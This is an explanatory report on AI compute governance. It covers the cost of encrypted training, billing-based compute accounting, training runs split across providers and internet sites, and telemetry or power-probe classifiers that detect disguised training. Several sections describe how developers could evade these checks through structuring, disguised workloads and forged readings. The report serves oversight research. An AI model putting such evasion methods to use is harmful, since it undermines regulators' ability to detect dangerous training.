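Heim and colleagues thought a monitor mainly needed to know what kind of workload was running and how much compute it used. An operator running a job under FHE normally knows both without inferring anything from power consumption or network traffic. If the hospital trained its model this way, the cloud company wouldn't see the scans, but it would know that it was training an image model, how large the model was and how long the training took. So FHE does much less than a TEE to support premise 2, the claim that encryption removes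 too much of what providers can observe. Only rules that depend on the data themselves, such as the rescinded American threshold for biological sequences, would be as hard to enforce as with a TEE.

A customer could in principle also hide the program by encrypting it and having the company run a general-purpose interpreter on it. That would add to an already enormous computational overhead, and the company would still know the maximum size of the job.

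### How slow encrypted language models are

Several groups have timed how long Llama-3-8B takes to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and produce the result needed for the first token of its answer.

| Source | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | One B200 | 241 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Eight B200s | 43 seconds |
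| You and colleagues | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest of these times and cites a time of 20 seconds for a rival system on the same eight-chip hardware. Without encryption, Jayashankar and colleagues needed 0.02 seconds on one B200 and 0.03 seconds on one H100. Encryption therefore made their system about 12,000 times slower on a single chip. The best encrypted result on an H100 is about 3,000 times slower than unencrypted inference.

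Generating an answer takes much longer. Park and colleagues needed 33 seconds for each output token with Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090s, even though they encrypted only the last 128 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take almost three hours.

These times are falling quickly. NEXUS, an earlier system, would have needed an estimated 13,271 seconds for the 128-token task on four A100s. Jayashankar and colleagues did it in 155 seconds on the same number of A100s, and You and colleagues in 59. Better software alone made the task about 200 times faster, although the NEXUS figure is an estimate for a system that nobody had optimised for this task. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) still puts the gap between encrypted and ordinary inference at roughly four orders of magnitude.

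A much faster alternative requires the customer to do part of the computation. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the customer adds random masks to the data before sending it to the company. The company multiplies the masked data by the model's matrices, which is most of the computation, and the customer removes the masks and does the non-linear steps. Masking adds almost nothing to the company's computation. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the customer's side spent only 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

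But the two sides have to exchange messages for each round of multiplication, so they need a very fast connection. Merbaum and colleagues suggest putting a trusted GPU, such as one in a TEE, next to the untrusted ones, but the method would then depend on trusted hardware again. A few protected chips might then hide the data of far more ordinary ones. The operator of the ordinary chips would know the model, though a similar system called MOSAIC hides that too. Both systems are for inference, not training.

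### What a large training run would cost

The few measurements of encrypted training involve tiny models. In *Felid*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a two-layer language model on one H200. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of additional ones. One batch of 16 short texts took 650.6 seconds, eight times faster than the method from *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) on the same hardware.

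The two layers have about 14 million weights and the batch contained about 2,000 tokens, so the same work without encryption takes very roughly 10^11 operations. The encrypted system therefore completed around 200 million useful operations per second. Heim and colleagues estimate that an H100 completes about 220 trillion per second in a large training run, and an H200 has about the same processing power. That makes encrypted training about a million times slower.

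This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since nobody has tried encrypted training on a large model. A more optimistic estimate would assume that training could be as efficient as the best encrypted inference. The 94.5-second result on one H100 is equivalent to about 22 billion useful operations per second, 10,000 times slower than the same training rate. Training is unlikely to be that efficient, because training on encrypted data produces encrypted weights, while the inference systems use unencrypted ones. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes much more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

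| Size of a 90-day run | H100s needed without encryption | If 10,000 times slower | If a million times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | 60 | 600,000 | 60 million |
| 10^26 operations | 60,000 | 600 million | 60 billion |

No one could do the larger run. Even on the optimistic estimate, the smaller one would occupy about a third of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. Someone who secretly rented 1,000 H100s and trained a model under FHE would get as much done as with a tenth of one H100 without encryption. The job would also attract more attention than its real size warranted, because an operator counting chip-hours would think it was thousands of times larger.

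### How much faster it would have to be

Several companies are building chips specifically for FHE, and Intel demonstrated one, Heracles, in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, it is between 1,074 and 5,547 times faster at FHE operations than a 24-core Intel Xeon. The Xeon is an ordinary server processor, while the times above come from GPUs, so these figures don't show that Heracles would close the gap. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes Heracles as more of a proof of concept than a useful product.

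The advantage over GPUs seems to be much smaller. *WHET* (2026) presents a chip design that would be 12 to 15 times faster than a GPU library running on a B200. Jayashankar and colleagues found that eight B200s came within a factor of 4.4 of the simulated speed of the best specialised design they compared. They also point out that the designs they compared can't run models like Llama-3-8B, which don't fit into the chips' memory.

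If encryption slowed computing by 100 times, a run of 10^23 operations would need 6,000 H100s for 90 days, which a large company or a government could manage. Reaching that slowdown would take a 100-fold improvement on the optimistic estimate, or a 10,000-fold improvement on the estimate from actual encrypted training. A chip 15 times faster than today's GPUs would not be enough by itself, but it might be if combined with a large improvement in software. A run of 10^26 operations would need 600,000 H100s for 90 days even at a slowdown of 10 times.

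The software has improved so much since NEXUS that encrypted training may eventually become practical. But if it came to depend on specialised chips, a customer would need thousands of them, and the chips would have few other uses. Governments could track them through the supply chain, as Shavit proposed for AI chips, and would have far fewer innocent buyers to rule out.

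## Measuring computing use from outside, and training runs split across accounts

Even with confidential computing, a provider knows which chips a customer rented, how many, for how long and how they were wired together. It can also measure the electricity they use, the heat they give off and the data passing between machines and out of the building.

### Counting operations from the bill

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's workloads used. The simplest version needs only billing records. The number of chips, multiplied by each chip's peak speed and by the time the customer had them, gives the largest number of operations the customer could have performed. That total is also an upper limit for any single job, and the provider doesn't have to know what the jobs were.

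Chips rarely run at peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data. A job's utilisation is the fraction of peak speed it achieves. Multiplying the ceiling by an estimate of utilisation gives a guess at how much computing the customer actually did.

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about the same as an H100, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second when it trains a model at 40% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 operations would take one such chip 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours. Finishing the run in 90 days (2,160 hours) would take about 32,000 chips.

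Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the limits used in current laws and proposals. For the chip in this example, they work out as follows:

| Operations | Where the limit comes from | Chip-hours | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | A proposed international ban on larger runs | 690,000 | 320 |
| 10^25 | The European Union's AI Act | 6.9 million | 3,200 |
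| 10^26 | California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI | 69 million | 32,000 |

Encryption can't hide a run of 10^26 operations from the provider. A customer who takes 32,000 chips for three months is conspicuous whatever runs on them, and so is the bill. Macrocosmos, a company that trains models over the internet, puts the price of eight B200s at about $50 an hour in *Orion-100B*. At that price per chip, the largest run in the table would cost about $430 million and the smallest about $4 million. (B200s are faster than the chip in the example, so the real bills would be lower.)

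The smallest run is the size of an ordinary rental. The provider could count 320 chips as accurately as 32,000, but many customers might want a few hundred chips for three months, and the provider couldn't tell from the count which of them is training a model.

### How rough the estimate is

Heim and colleagues put the number of H100s needed for a run of 10^26 operations at 60,000, nearly twice the number in the table. They assumed 34% utilisation, and their total also implies a lower peak speed, about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second. So two reasonable sets of assumptions about the same chip can give chip counts that differ by nearly a factor of two.

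Encryption adds some uncertainty because a provider that can't see the program may not know whether the customer is using 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so to be safe, the provider has to calculate the ceiling from that higher speed.

Reading NVIDIA's standard "GPU utilization" figure from the chip would not correct for unused capacity, because the figure measures the share of time in which the chip was running any program at all. In AI Engineer (2026), a speaker from the company Krea described a training run whose dashboard showed 100% although the chips were not computing at full capacity. Power consumption is a better indicator, but Heim and colleagues note that it does not rise in proportion to computing speed, so a provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip.

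A real run shows how far off an outside estimate could be. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project that started at Stanford University, began training a model with 535 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) puts the training data at 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, that makes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports a slightly larger plan of 18.75 trillion tokens and 2.7 × 10^24 operations, on eleven racks of 72 GPUs for about three months.

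Suppose the owner of those racks knew only how many there were and how long Marin had them. Rahman lists the peak speed of such a rack as 1.62 × 10^17 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, eleven racks could perform up to 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, five times the planned amount. Assuming 40% utilisation would give 5.5 × 10^24, still twice the planned amount. The ceiling is above the European threshold, although the run itself is well below it. A ceiling below a threshold therefore shows that a customer can't have crossed it, but a customer whose ceiling is above the threshold may have done nothing that the rule covers.

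### Dividing a run into smaller rentals

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some criminals make several smaller deposits instead, which bankers call structuring. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) warns that AI developers could do the same by splitting a large project into parts that each stay below the reporting threshold.

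A training run can be divided into parts that follow one another, with each provider continuing from the weights the last one produced, or into parts that run at the same time in different places and combine their results. The parts may be spread across different accounts, companies or countries. Neither method needs confidential computing, but it makes the parts harder to recognise because the provider can't look inside a job and find a half-trained model.

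According to Heim and colleagues, a single provider can fairly easily spot a training run split across its own data centres, because it has all the records. They also thought that splitting a run across providers would be impractical. If the threshold is just above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part below the threshold. Few companies could supply parts of that size.

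That argument works only while the threshold stays close to the compute used to train the largest models. The threshold has been 10^26 operations since 2023, and a leading lab can now do a run of that size with a few per cent of its chips. If the run were split across accounts, each part would now be small compared with what the big providers sell.

Using several providers isn't suspicious in itself either. The cloud company CoreWeave quotes an engineer at its customer Periodic Labs, who says the firm runs large jobs on thousands of GPUs at CoreWeave and other providers. CoreWeave sells software that makes working across providers easier.

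### Adding the parts together again

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect divided runs with information they mostly have already. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten companies can host the training of a frontier model (one of the most advanced at the time).
- Each of them records the size, speed and data traffic of its customers' jobs.
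- Each of them checks who its customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants the finished model within about 18 months. If evading detection would take three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider the method a success, because the model would be out of date.

Each provider first measures three things about a job: the total number of operations, the number per second, and the rate at which the machines exchange data. A job counts as training if it exceeds the limits for all three, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two of them. The limit for the total is far below the legal threshold, for example 10^24 operations when the legal threshold is 10^26, so that the scheme detects the parts of a divided run.

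The second step adds up each customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

The limit on speed can catch many split training runs without anyone adding up the providers' reports. At that limit, a customer would need three years to perform 10^26 operations, averaging about 10^18 per second, which takes roughly 2,600 of the chips in the earlier example. Suppose a developer rents 32,000 chips from ten providers in turn, for nine days each. Each provider counts only 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian limit, but sees the customer running at twelve times the permitted speed. If the developer instead rents 4,000 chips from each of eight providers at the same time, each part of the run is still too fast. For a slower run,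 or one split into more parts, the scheme has to rely on adding up the reports.

Disguising a training run as another kind of job doesn't reduce these numbers. Seferis and Fist point out that a customer can add fake activity to the run but can't remove the operations that training needs.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defence depends on each provider's ability to recognise the work on its own chips, and that it "collapses" if tenants can disguise training as another kind of job.

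"Collapses" seems too strong for the very largest runs. The scheme flags any job of that size, whatever it looks like, and Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford such jobs. The disguise matters when a flagged job is inspected. If the job runs in confidential mode, the provider can't look at the code to find out what the job is, so it has to rely on the customer's cooperation or on outside measurements.

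For lower thresholds, Rahman and Tajdari are right. If the legal limit were 10^24, the same three-year rule would apply to anyone with about 26 chips, which is three or four servers. A regulator could hardly inspect everyone who rents that many, so it would need a way to tell which of them were training models.

The method also works on one customer at a time, so a developer with several convincing false identities would look like several small customers.

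### How far training over the internet has come

Parts of a training run that run at the same time have to communicate. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites average their changes after every step. A full set of changes is about as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over home internet connections, at 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years.

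Seferis and Fist relied on network traffic to detect split training runs. Two copies of a model that exchange a model's worth of data at every step produce an enormous amount of traffic, whereas a training job normally sends almost nothing to the outside world. They knew of experiments that cut the traffic by a factor of 500, but thought the remainder would still be easy to see. Those experiments used four servers and models with at most a billion weights, so it was unclear whether the technique would work for larger models. They said their method would fail for training that needs almost no communication.

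The 500-fold reduction comes from DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Newer methods also compress the changes, for instance by sending only the largest and saving the rest for a later exchange.

These methods now work for much larger models. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72.7 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as the work of about 20 separate participants, each with eight B200s. Rahman reports that its developers compressed the participants' exchanges by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and that the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. Macrocosmos has since announced that distributed training has reached models with 100 billion weights.

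In Covenant-72B, every participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research removed this requirement by dividing the model among participants. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run, open to anyone, in which 330 contributors trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. Most of them used consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place.

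These runs are small compared with the thresholds. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than half of the lowest threshold in the table and about a two-hundredth of the highest. Pluralis's run took about 2.6 × 10^22. Marin, with eleven racks, planned more than five times as many operations as Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At the end of 2025, they were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. Epoch expects gathering enough chips to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, and doubts that internet training will catch up this decade.

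Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, because the copies of the model at different sites drift apart and averaging them wastes some of the work. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. This loss may shrink. In *SPICE* (2026), a study from November, each site exchanged fewer values with more of the other sites, which improved results when bandwidth was scarce and limited the loss from adding sites.

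Large companies have a legitimate reason to train across distant sites, which is that finding enough electricity in one place is hard. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run split across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would be no easier to hide, since each site would still be among the largest data centres in the world. But if such runs became common, heavy traffic between AI data centres would no longer be suspicious.

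### What a hidden network would cost

Rahman, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how much a developer would have to spend to break each limit using only small sites. The strictest proposal would make owners register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulation, every site stays below that threshold, has an ordinary internet connection and runs for about two years.

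| Operations, after subtracting losses from distance | Approximate number of sites | Cost of hardware | Size of an efficient run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,700 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first row shows a serious problem for the proposed ban. A modest-sized company could afford two small sites and the $1.6 million cost, and even if the estimate is several times too low, the ban would be hard to enforce by looking for big buildings.

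The last row is less alarming than it looks, because the limited memory at each site forces the developer to train a model that is too small for the amount of compute. The $3.8 billion therefore buys a model about as good as one from an efficient run using a fifth of the compute. Rahman notes that developers often want smaller models because they are cheaper to use afterwards, so this somewhat overstates the loss. California's law sets penalties of up to $1 million, and no developer would build thousands of hidden sites to avoid that. The expense would make sense only under a much harsher rule, such as a ban.

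Two years is a plausible length for a training run only if a treaty has slowed the rest of the field. At today's pace, by Rahman's own calculation, a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. Rahman writes that six-month runs would also exceed the limits, but the budgets in the table would then buy only about a quarter as many operations as in two years. To match the two-year total, the developer would need at least four times the hardware, and using more sites would increase the losses.

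The simulation also extrapolates well beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted its main efficiency figures to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many copies. The result for 10^26 depends heavily on this extrapolation, while the result for 10^24 needs little of it.

The developer in this scenario owns the chips, so no cloud company has records to report. Rahman's results therefore show a gap in rules about hardware. They are weaker evidence on whether a cloud customer could split a training run among providers that compare their records.

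Rahman's preferred remedies therefore include a register of chips, inspections at short notice, rewards for whistleblowers and a registration rule that counts memory as well as speed. The memory rule would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 operations by about half. Splitting a run across thousands of sites also adds a risk for the developer, because any of the many people needed to install and maintain the sites could report it.

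A regulator interested in runs of 10^26 operations doesn't need to watch every computer. The 330 contributors to Pluralis's run together did about one four-thousandth of that amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over all distributed computing. That argument is much stronger against a limit of 10^24. The paper adds that the ability to detect frontier training physically could erode within a decade if these methods keep improving.

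### What traffic between sites would reveal

Anyone who handles the encrypted messages between sites can still see their size, timing and next stop. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, over the internet in 2024 worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged data for seven. An observer at any of the sites would have seen this cycle repeat for weeks.

Compression has made the signal fainter. At four bytes per weight, one full set of changes for Covenant-72B would be about 290 gigabytes. Compressed by a factor of 146, it would be about 2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) points out that developers can also make the rhythm less regular.

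Rahman calculates that a site taking part in a training run of more than 10^25 operations would need less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average speed of an American household connection. An internet company would have little chance of finding such a site among millions of homes. Rahman rates this kind of monitoring as very ineffective and thinks a determined developer could disguise both the timing and the destination of the traffic.

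A cloud company can learn more from the traffic than an internet provider can, because it knows that the traffic comes from rented AI chips. A steady 40 megabits per second adds up to about 430 gigabytes a day, and cloud companies already meter the data that leaves their clusters and sometimes charge for it. But a customer might also send that much data by backing up a model or serving videos to the public.

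Months of steady data exchange between two clusters rented from different companies would be better evidence, especially if both rentals started in the same week. Neither company can see this alone, because each knows the size of its own cluster and the internet address at the other end, but not what is behind that address. Kryś and colleagues think monitoring data volumes and addresses might reveal a split run, but that detection will be difficult unless providers share what they know.

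### What providers would have to share

Seferis and Fist's method would need roughly four pieces of information about each large job:

- **Who the customer is.** A code can replace the name, but every provider has to use the same code for the same customer, including any companies that the customer secretly controls.
- **The chips and the dates.** The type and number of chips, with the start and end of the rental, give the ceiling on operations and the speed.
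- **The kind of job.** The provider's judgement of whether the job could be training keeps the number of inspections manageable.
- **Outside traffic.** The amount of data leaving and entering the cluster, the times and the addresses at the other end would show which jobs belong together.

None of this includes the customer's code, data or model, so providers could share it even if every job ran in confidential mode. Only the third item depends on recognising what the chips are doing.

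The reports would still be commercially sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them how much compute a developer was using and when its next big training run had started. Heim and colleagues also warn that competition law may restrict what rival cloud companies can tell each other. Sending the reports to a regulator would avoid some of these difficulties, because the providers would not see each other's figures.

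The amount of reporting depends heavily on the legal threshold. If the reporting threshold is a hundredth of the legal one, as in Seferis and Fist's example, a legal threshold of 10^26 would require cloud companies to report customers who use about 320 chips for 90 days. A legal threshold of 10^25 would lower that to about 32 chips, and many smaller cloud companies would have to report too.

Seferis and Fist consider politics the main obstacle, since the United States, the European Union and China would all have to take part. An incomplete scheme could still catch some split runs. If a developer placed a quarter of a run with a company that refused to report, the regulator would still count the other three quarters, which might be enough to prompt an inspection.

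## Telling training from other work without reading the code

A bill for a few hundred chips doesn't show whether they are training a model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather. Workload classification means judging from outside what kind of job is running. Two studies from 2026 tested how well it works when someone is trying to hide training.

### What training does that inference does not

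In a forward pass, a model turns an input into an output. Inference consists only of forward passes. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a token costs about three times as much computing in training as in inference. (This is where the rule of six operations per weight per token comes from: two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass.)

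The chips then update the weights. An update takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing in memory, so the chips' arithmetic units are mostly idle. If several chips share the job, they also have to exchange their results. This cycle repeats throughout training, so power draw and traffic between chips rise and fall regularly.

Inference can still look much like training at any one moment. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 awkward non-training jobs on an H100 and measured how many operations the chip performed per byte it moved to or from memory. In 101 cases (35%), the figure fell within the range for training. Reading a long prompt matched training almost exactly, while generating an answer one token at a time did not. A classifier therefore needs to track how a job's readings change over time.

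Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove the extra energy used by the backward pass. This holds for a given number of tokens, but a power meter won't necessarily reveal hidden training, because the provider doesn't know how many tokens a job has processed. A chip running at full power for an hour uses the same energy whether it trains on one million tokens or only reads three million.

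### Nine readings, once a second

Earlier classifiers labeled jobs with about 95% accuracy in data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster where nobody was disguising their work.

Rahman and Tajdari built a new classifier and spent five rounds trying to fool it. They used nine readings from NVIDIA's standard software: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the CPU. They took each reading once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the job. Reading the chip's detailed performance counters instead can make a job take at least 13 times as long.

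They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 disguised ones, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

The classifier is a random forest that combines the results of 400 decision trees. It calculates 166 statistics for each 30-second stretch of a job, such as average power and how regularly the power rises and falls.

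In each round, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. After retraining, it recognised all 20 kinds of disguise every time. A real opponent might use a disguise that nobody has catalogued, so the researchers also tested the classifier on each kind after leaving that kind out of the training data.

| Test | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The whole collection of runs | 98.2% |
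| Unseen disguises, average of 18 kinds | 95.2% |
| Unseen disguises, average of all 20 kinds | 92.2% |
| The worst kind | 42.6% |
| The four kinds that used several GPUs | 99.6 to 100% |

The 95.2% average leaves out two kinds of disguise whose designer could examine the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier. One of them was the worst case, and the classifier recognised the other 87.4% of the time. (The later study by Gargiulo and Kulp gives the average for all 20 kinds as 98.2%, which is actually the figure for the whole collection.)

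The average detection rates are a poor guide to what a determined developer could do, because someone hiding a training run would want a disguise that the classifier often misses. The classifier caught five of the 20 kinds of disguise less than 90% of the time.

However, the developer needs a copy of the classifier to find out which disguises work. Rahman and Tajdari compare their last round to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. They have released their classifier and invited others to try to beat it. Public testing is a good way to improve it, but a regulator would have to train its own version and keep it secret.

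The worst case also involved a limited kind of training, in which the disguised job fine-tuned an existing model by changing only a small set of added weights. Someone might use this to adapt an open model for a harmful purpose, but developers don't create new frontier models this way.

The results for several GPUs are more relevant to large training runs, which always use many chips. The classifier did better in those tests because the exchange of results between chips leaves additional traces. But the tests covered only four kinds of disguise, on single servers with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model in the training runs had 70 billion weights. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to be just as distinctive, though they haven't tested it.

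The paper lists another gap that matters more for a cloud company. None of its inference runs imitated a service with many simultaneous users, such as a chatbot. Traffic to such a service rises and falls with demand, and nobody yet knows how often the classifier would mistake it for training.

### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. They measured changes in the current about 10 million times a second, in five-second recordings.

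Their 930 genuine recordings covered 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier similar to Rahman and Tajdari's sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, on models it hadn't seen before. (Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.)

The weight update was the best clue to training. The current is quieter during an update than during the forward and backward passes, and its fluctuations have a different mix of frequencies. Most of the useful information is in fairly slow changes in the current. Accuracy stayed above 92% when Gargiulo and Kulp discarded up to 255 of every 256 measurements, so a much simpler probe might be good enough.

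They also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise on all 17 models. The hardest to detect was again fine-tuning with a small set of additional weights. For this case they added a rule that relabels a recording as training if it contains the brief dip in power that an update causes.

| Disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by a classifier trained on the other three |
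|---|---|---|
| The three easier kinds | 74 to 100% | 99 to 100% |
| The hardest kind | 30 to 74% | 48 to 88% |
| The hardest kind, with the extra rule | 90 to 100% | 98 to 100% |

The extra rule improved the result a lot, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it with this particular disguise in mind. The 98% shows that a defender can learn to detect a known disguise, as Rahman and Tajdari also found, but it shows less about new disguises. They set the rule's sensitivity so that it caused no false alarms in the genuine recordings. When they set it using only some of those recordings, it caused some false alarms in the rest.

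The inference recordings are also unusual because the models only read text and never generated any. In one way this made the test harder, because reading text is the part of inference that most resembles training. But generating text token by token takes up much of a chatbot's running time, and memory speed limits generation much as it limits a weight update. Generation might therefore also produce dips and trigger the extra rule.

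### What a disguise costs

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much each disguise slowed training on four of the models. Speed fell by 28.1% to 69.3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, so a 90-day job would take 125 to 293 days.

A developer in a hurry could rent more chips instead. In the earlier example, 10^26 operations in 90 days took about 32,000 chips. With the same losses, a disguised run would need between 45,000 and 104,000. The disguise makes the job look less like training, but it raises the rental bill and makes it harder to stay below a limit on the number of chips.

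The extra chips needed to disguise a run are easier to afford when the run is small. A run of 10^24 operations would need between about 450 and 1,040 chips instead of 320, which a company with a strong motive could afford. Gargiulo and Kulp measured these losses on one GPU, so the losses could be quite different for a run across thousands of chips.

### How many alarms would be real

A classifier with 98% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms, because honest jobs vastly outnumber hidden training runs. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06%, which is how often their classifier labelled other work as training. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 jobs that involve no training and five more that are training runs in disguise:

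- The 1,000 innocent jobs produce about 31 false alarms.
- If the classifier catches all five hidden runs, the company gets 36 alarms.
- Five of the 36 are real, or about one in seven.

If all five runs used the worst-case disguise, the classifier would catch about two of them, and about one in 15 alarms would be real. Even if it caught all five, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.5% for half the alarms to be real.

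This example treats 3.06% as the chance of a false alarm for a whole job, but the figure appears to apply to each 30-second stretch, and a 90-day job contains 259,200 of those. If the mistakes were scattered at random, the company could easily tell an innocent job from a hidden run by counting alarms for an hour. An innocent job would produce about four alarms in 120 stretches, while a hidden run that the classifier caught 43% of the time would produce about 51.

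But the mistakes probably aren't random. If an unusual simulation looks like training for 30 seconds, it may well look like training all day. In that case waiting wouldn't help, and the company would still have to investigate a group of innocent customers. The published figures don't show how random the mistakes are.

The company can also choose how sure the classifier must be before it raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to avoid missing anything, while a cloud company would want fewer to avoid bothering its customers.

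False alarms matter less if the limit is near 10^26 operations, because few customers can rent enough chips to reach it. If the limit is near 10^24, one false alarm for every 33 innocent jobs could lead to a great many investigations.

### Forged readings

An operator training a forbidden model could send the regulator readings recorded during an ordinary inference job. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would reveal this, since the readings really do come from inference.

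Rahman and Tajdari consider two opponents, a cloud tenant and an operator that controls all of the software. Their results hold against the operator only if it can't alter the readings inside the chip, replace them on the way to the regulator, or swap the classifier for one that labels everything as inference. Today's chips don't rule out any of these attacks, although future ones could sign their readings.

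A regulator can instead measure power at the wall, which the operator can't fake in software. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a cheap household power meter. In ordinary jobs, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported, so the meter would have exposed a large false reading. The meter also picked up activity that the GPU's readings missed. Some disguised workloads kept the CPU so busy that the rest of the computer, excluding the GPU, drew about 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 in ordinary AI and scientific jobs.

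Gargiulo and Kulp's probe follows the same principle, but the regulator has to own it, get it into the building and probably keep staff there. The probe also needs protection against tampering.

A regulator wouldn't need a probe on every chip. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and 32,000 of them are training one model, 20 probes on randomly chosen chips have a better than 99.9% chance of measuring at least one of them. The regulator would need about 935 probes for a 95% chance of finding a run that uses only 320 of the chips. The operator also mustn't know which chips have probes, or it could keep the secret job away from them.

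*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tries to do without trusted hardware. In Monfared and colleagues' method, a remote inspector sends the GPU a puzzle containing fresh random numbers and times the answer. In one version, the GPU multiplies large matrices, the operation that makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in language models. If the chip is busy with another job, the answer should come late. Another test times a calculation to check whether data are in the GPU's own memory.

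Such tests could expose an operator who claims a busy chip is idle. They seem less useful against one who admits the chip is busy but lies about why, because a late answer doesn't show what the other job is. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as rough indicators, not proof.

### What a provider can still read in confidential mode

Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp report running any job in confidential mode, so applying their results to encrypted jobs is an inference. Its strength depends on which readings the provider can still get from those jobs.

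A cloud provider would have to ask its customer for most of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings, and the customer could change them before passing them on. NVIDIA assigns each confidential GPU to one virtual machine, and Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that only the driver inside that virtual machine can then use the GPU. The standard readings come through that driver, and Asad and Grunseid could record them only because they controlled the virtual machine.

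This means the tenant, rather than the operator, could forge readings. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that a tenant can't interfere with what the provider measures. In confidential mode, that assumption holds only for measurements taken outside the tenant's virtual machine.

The small maintenance computer in each server offers one way to monitor its work without reading the code. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, a guide to managing its servers, this computer normally gives the operator each GPU's power draw, total energy use and temperature in a B200 server. In H100 and H200 servers, it gives each GPU's average power. It also measures the whole server's power draw.

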